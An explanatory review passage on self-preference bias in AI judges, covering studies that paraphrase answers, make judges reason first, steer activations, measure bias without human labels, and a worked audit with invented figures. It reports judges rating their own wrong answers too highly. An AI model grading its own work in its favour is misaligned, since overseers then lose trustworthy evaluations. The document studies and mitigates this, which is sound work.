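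Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and unearned self-preference rose. They suggest that once the style is the same, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own.

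This result does not fit well with a simple version of the familiarity account, which predicts that a judge will rate the other answer higher once it is in familiar words. Another possible explanation is that judges paraphrase an argument badly when they rate the answer as wrong, as models did with translations in the study by Xu and colleagues. The annotators would not have caught this because they checked only the synonym edits.

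A further test set style against belief by attaching the judge's reasoning to the other model's choice and the other model's reasoning to the judge's choice. The three stronger judges chose the other model's correct option more often, because their own reasoning came with it. The two weaker judges became more likely to pick their original wrong option. So style has some influence on stronger judges, even against their own earlier choice.

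Code is better suited to rewriting because tests can confirm that the program still does the same thing. When Qwen3-Coder restyled the code, Llama-3.3-70B chose GPT-3.5's correct program over its own faulty one in 54.5% of cases, up from 22.7%. Llama-3.1-70B improved against three of six opponents and stayed the same against the other three. Some of these comparisons appear to use only a handful of programs.

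Rewriting needs an extra model call for every answer, and it changes the text being graded, so it is unsuitable when the prose itself is under review. It can also make a judge less likely to vote for its own answer when that answer deserves to win. Across all questions with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also found that self-preference is affected by the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

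### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that has to answer with a single letter can't work through the problem first. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues therefore compared bare verdicts with verdicts given after step-by-step reasoning and after the much longer reasoning of models trained for it. In mathematics and on knowledge questions, every judge chose its own wrong answers less often when it reasoned first, and least often with long reasoning. The relative improvement was larger in mathematics and code than on knowledge questions. However, the long-reasoning judges were separate models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they differed from the other judges in more than the length of their reasoning.

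Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step version with the matched-answer control and described the results as inconsistent. The table gives averages over five judges, calculated from the paper's results. "Difference" is what remains after the control.

| Task | Own losing answers, no reasoning | With reasoning | Difference, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.8% | 36.9% | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
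| Knowledge | 56.3% | 60.2% | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Code | 30.9% | 28.7% | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |

Reasoning barely changed the judges' confidence in their own losing answers. But the part of that confidence that depends on the answer being their own fell on knowledge questions and in code, and it was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task. This is more encouraging than Roytburg and colleagues suggest, but the comparison is not clean because the number of losing answers differs so much with and without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B on knowledge questions, there were 70 without reasoning and 785 with it.

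Pombal and colleagues varied how much two judges reasoned on IFEval and saw no reduction in bias. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. For each judge, the margins of error for the two ratios overlap.

The ratio of a judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs to its rate on other outputs can rise even while the judge improves. If reasoning cuts false passes from 10% to 5% for the judge's own outputs and from 10% to 3% for others, the judge makes half as many errors in its own favour, but the ratio rises from 1 to 1.67. Some of the conflict between these studies may come from this difference in measurement.

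Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's bias. It did in the study by Gupta and colleagues, but only because the model more often declined to judge its own option.

Having the judge reason is probably worthwhile where it can check the steps, as in mathematics and code. Reasoning helps most clearly with ordinary mistakes, which supports the view that much of the error comes from hard questions. Nobody has shown that it reliably removes the rest of the error.

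### Changing the judge's activations

A more invasive remedy edits the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, called activations. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three unrelated models supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers then calculated a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of possible activations:

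vector = average activations for fair verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

Adding a small multiple of this vector while the judge reads should make the judge fairer. They also optimised a second kind of vector to make the judge more likely to vote for GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on the reference verdicts.

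The table shows the share of votes that each method reversed when the prompt hid the author. A perfect remedy would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always voted for GPT-3.5 would reverse all of its undeserved votes for itself. It would also reverse all of its deserved votes for itself and none of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. The averaged vector comes close to producing such a judge, and the optimised vector overturns about half of all correct decisions. Fine-tuning has the best balance, but Barzdukas and colleagues write that they trained on all the examples of each kind, so the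 judge may have been tested on cases it had already seen.

The reference verdicts are also a problem. People who checked 283 of them agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of those used to classify Llama's votes as undeserved. In more than half of those cases, people sided with Llama's original choice, so by their standard, reversing nearly all of these votes would create more errors than it fixed.

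Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. The experiment shows that a fairly simple change inside a small model can push its verdicts away from its own text, but not that the vector represents a "self". Barzdukas and colleagues suspect that self-preference involves several directions, or that no linear direction captures it. They also say that the judge's sensitivity to order interfered with their results.

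### Measuring bias without human labels

Choosing the fairest judge requires measuring the bias of several, and human labels are expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, by Jinming Yang, Zheng Hu and colleagues, proposes a cheaper method and applies it to 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each model's answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Scoring all 2,000 answers cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

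Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Bias is the difference between two rates:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of other models' pairs in which it picks a designated answer in both orders

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time. Its baseline was 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307, the highest of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models', and three were close to neutral.

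Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for length or style, but I don't think it does. When neither answer is the judge's own, either one can be the designated answer, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers. But a judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself. The measure can't separate a preference for the kind of answer the judge writes from a preference for its own answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated out family preference either.

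A judge's ability to recognise the better answer was a poor guide to how biased it was. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 both did so 82% of the time, but their biases were 0.024 and 0.226 respectively. The researchers call capable judges that favour themselves "Machiavellian", though they did not test whether the judges were acting strategically.

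Yang and colleagues ask the judge to choose between the two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the majority decides the winner. The idea is that a general impression, such as a familiar style, is less likely to decide five specific questions than one vague one. In four judges with high bias, they report that this method reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall average was calculated. Asking the same judges to reason first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

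The method needs only a new prompt and a somewhat longer reply, and judges using it could still spot clearly better answers. The separate choices probably matter more than the list of qualities, because listing criteria made almost no difference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

### An audit of one judge

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company wants a model, J, to grade programs, including J's own. It collects 400 problems for which J and an unrelated model have each written a program and exactly one of the two passes the tests. J's program passes on 280 problems and the other model's on 120. The company shows J each pair in both orders, without the models' names, in a fresh conversation.

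1. Measure the preference. J's average confidence in its own program is 0.93 when the program passes and 0.45 when it fails. Its overall bias is (0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.45) − 0.7 = 0.086. The 0.45 is the figure to investigate. If it were close to zero, the company could stop here.

2. Replace J's failed programs with unrelated models' failed programs for the same problems. J's confidence in these is 0.33, so the difference is 0.12. With a standard deviation of 0.4 over 120 problems, the standard error is about 0.037, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the error would occur whoever had written the program, and the remedy for that part is a better grader, or simply running the tests. A difference near zero would have meant that J was just bad at grading hard problems.

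3. Give the same pairs to an unrelated judge of similar ability. It gives J's failed programs 0.30 and the substitutes 0.26. J's bugs are slightly harder to spot, which accounts for 0.04 and leaves 0.08 that is specific to J. If this judge had also shown a difference of 0.12, there would be no sign of favouritism.

4. Try failed programs by J's relatives. J gives them 0.39, although the unrelated judge rates them no higher than the substitutes. J therefore favours its family as well, and a related model would be a poor replacement. A figure of 0.33 would have meant that the preference stopped at J's own work.

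5. Restyle the failed programs and keep only the versions that give the same test results. J's confidence in its own falls from 0.45 to 0.40, while the substitutes stay at 0.33. So 0.05 of the remaining 0.08 seems to depend on style. If nothing had changed, J's beliefs about the right solution would be the likelier cause. The company can also ask J which programs it wrote and measure their perplexity. A fall that tracks J's claims of authorship points to recognition, and one that tracks perplexity points to familiarity.

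6. Add the cues back one at a time. J gives its failed programs 0.49 under the label "yours", 0.41 under "another model's" and 0.58 when they appear as its own earlier reply. The company should remove labels and never let J review code in the conversation where it wrote it. If the figures hadn't moved, these precautions would be unnecessary for J.

7. Keep the label "yours" and vary what a high score leads to. Only a bonus that changes with the consequences would be evidence of an aim.

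8. Apply a remedy and repeat the first check on all 400 problems. Suppose a panel of three unrelated models gives J's failed programs 0.25 and its working programs 0.92. The panel is then a clear improvement. If confidence in the working programs had dropped to 0.60, the company would have replaced a bias towards J with a bias against it.
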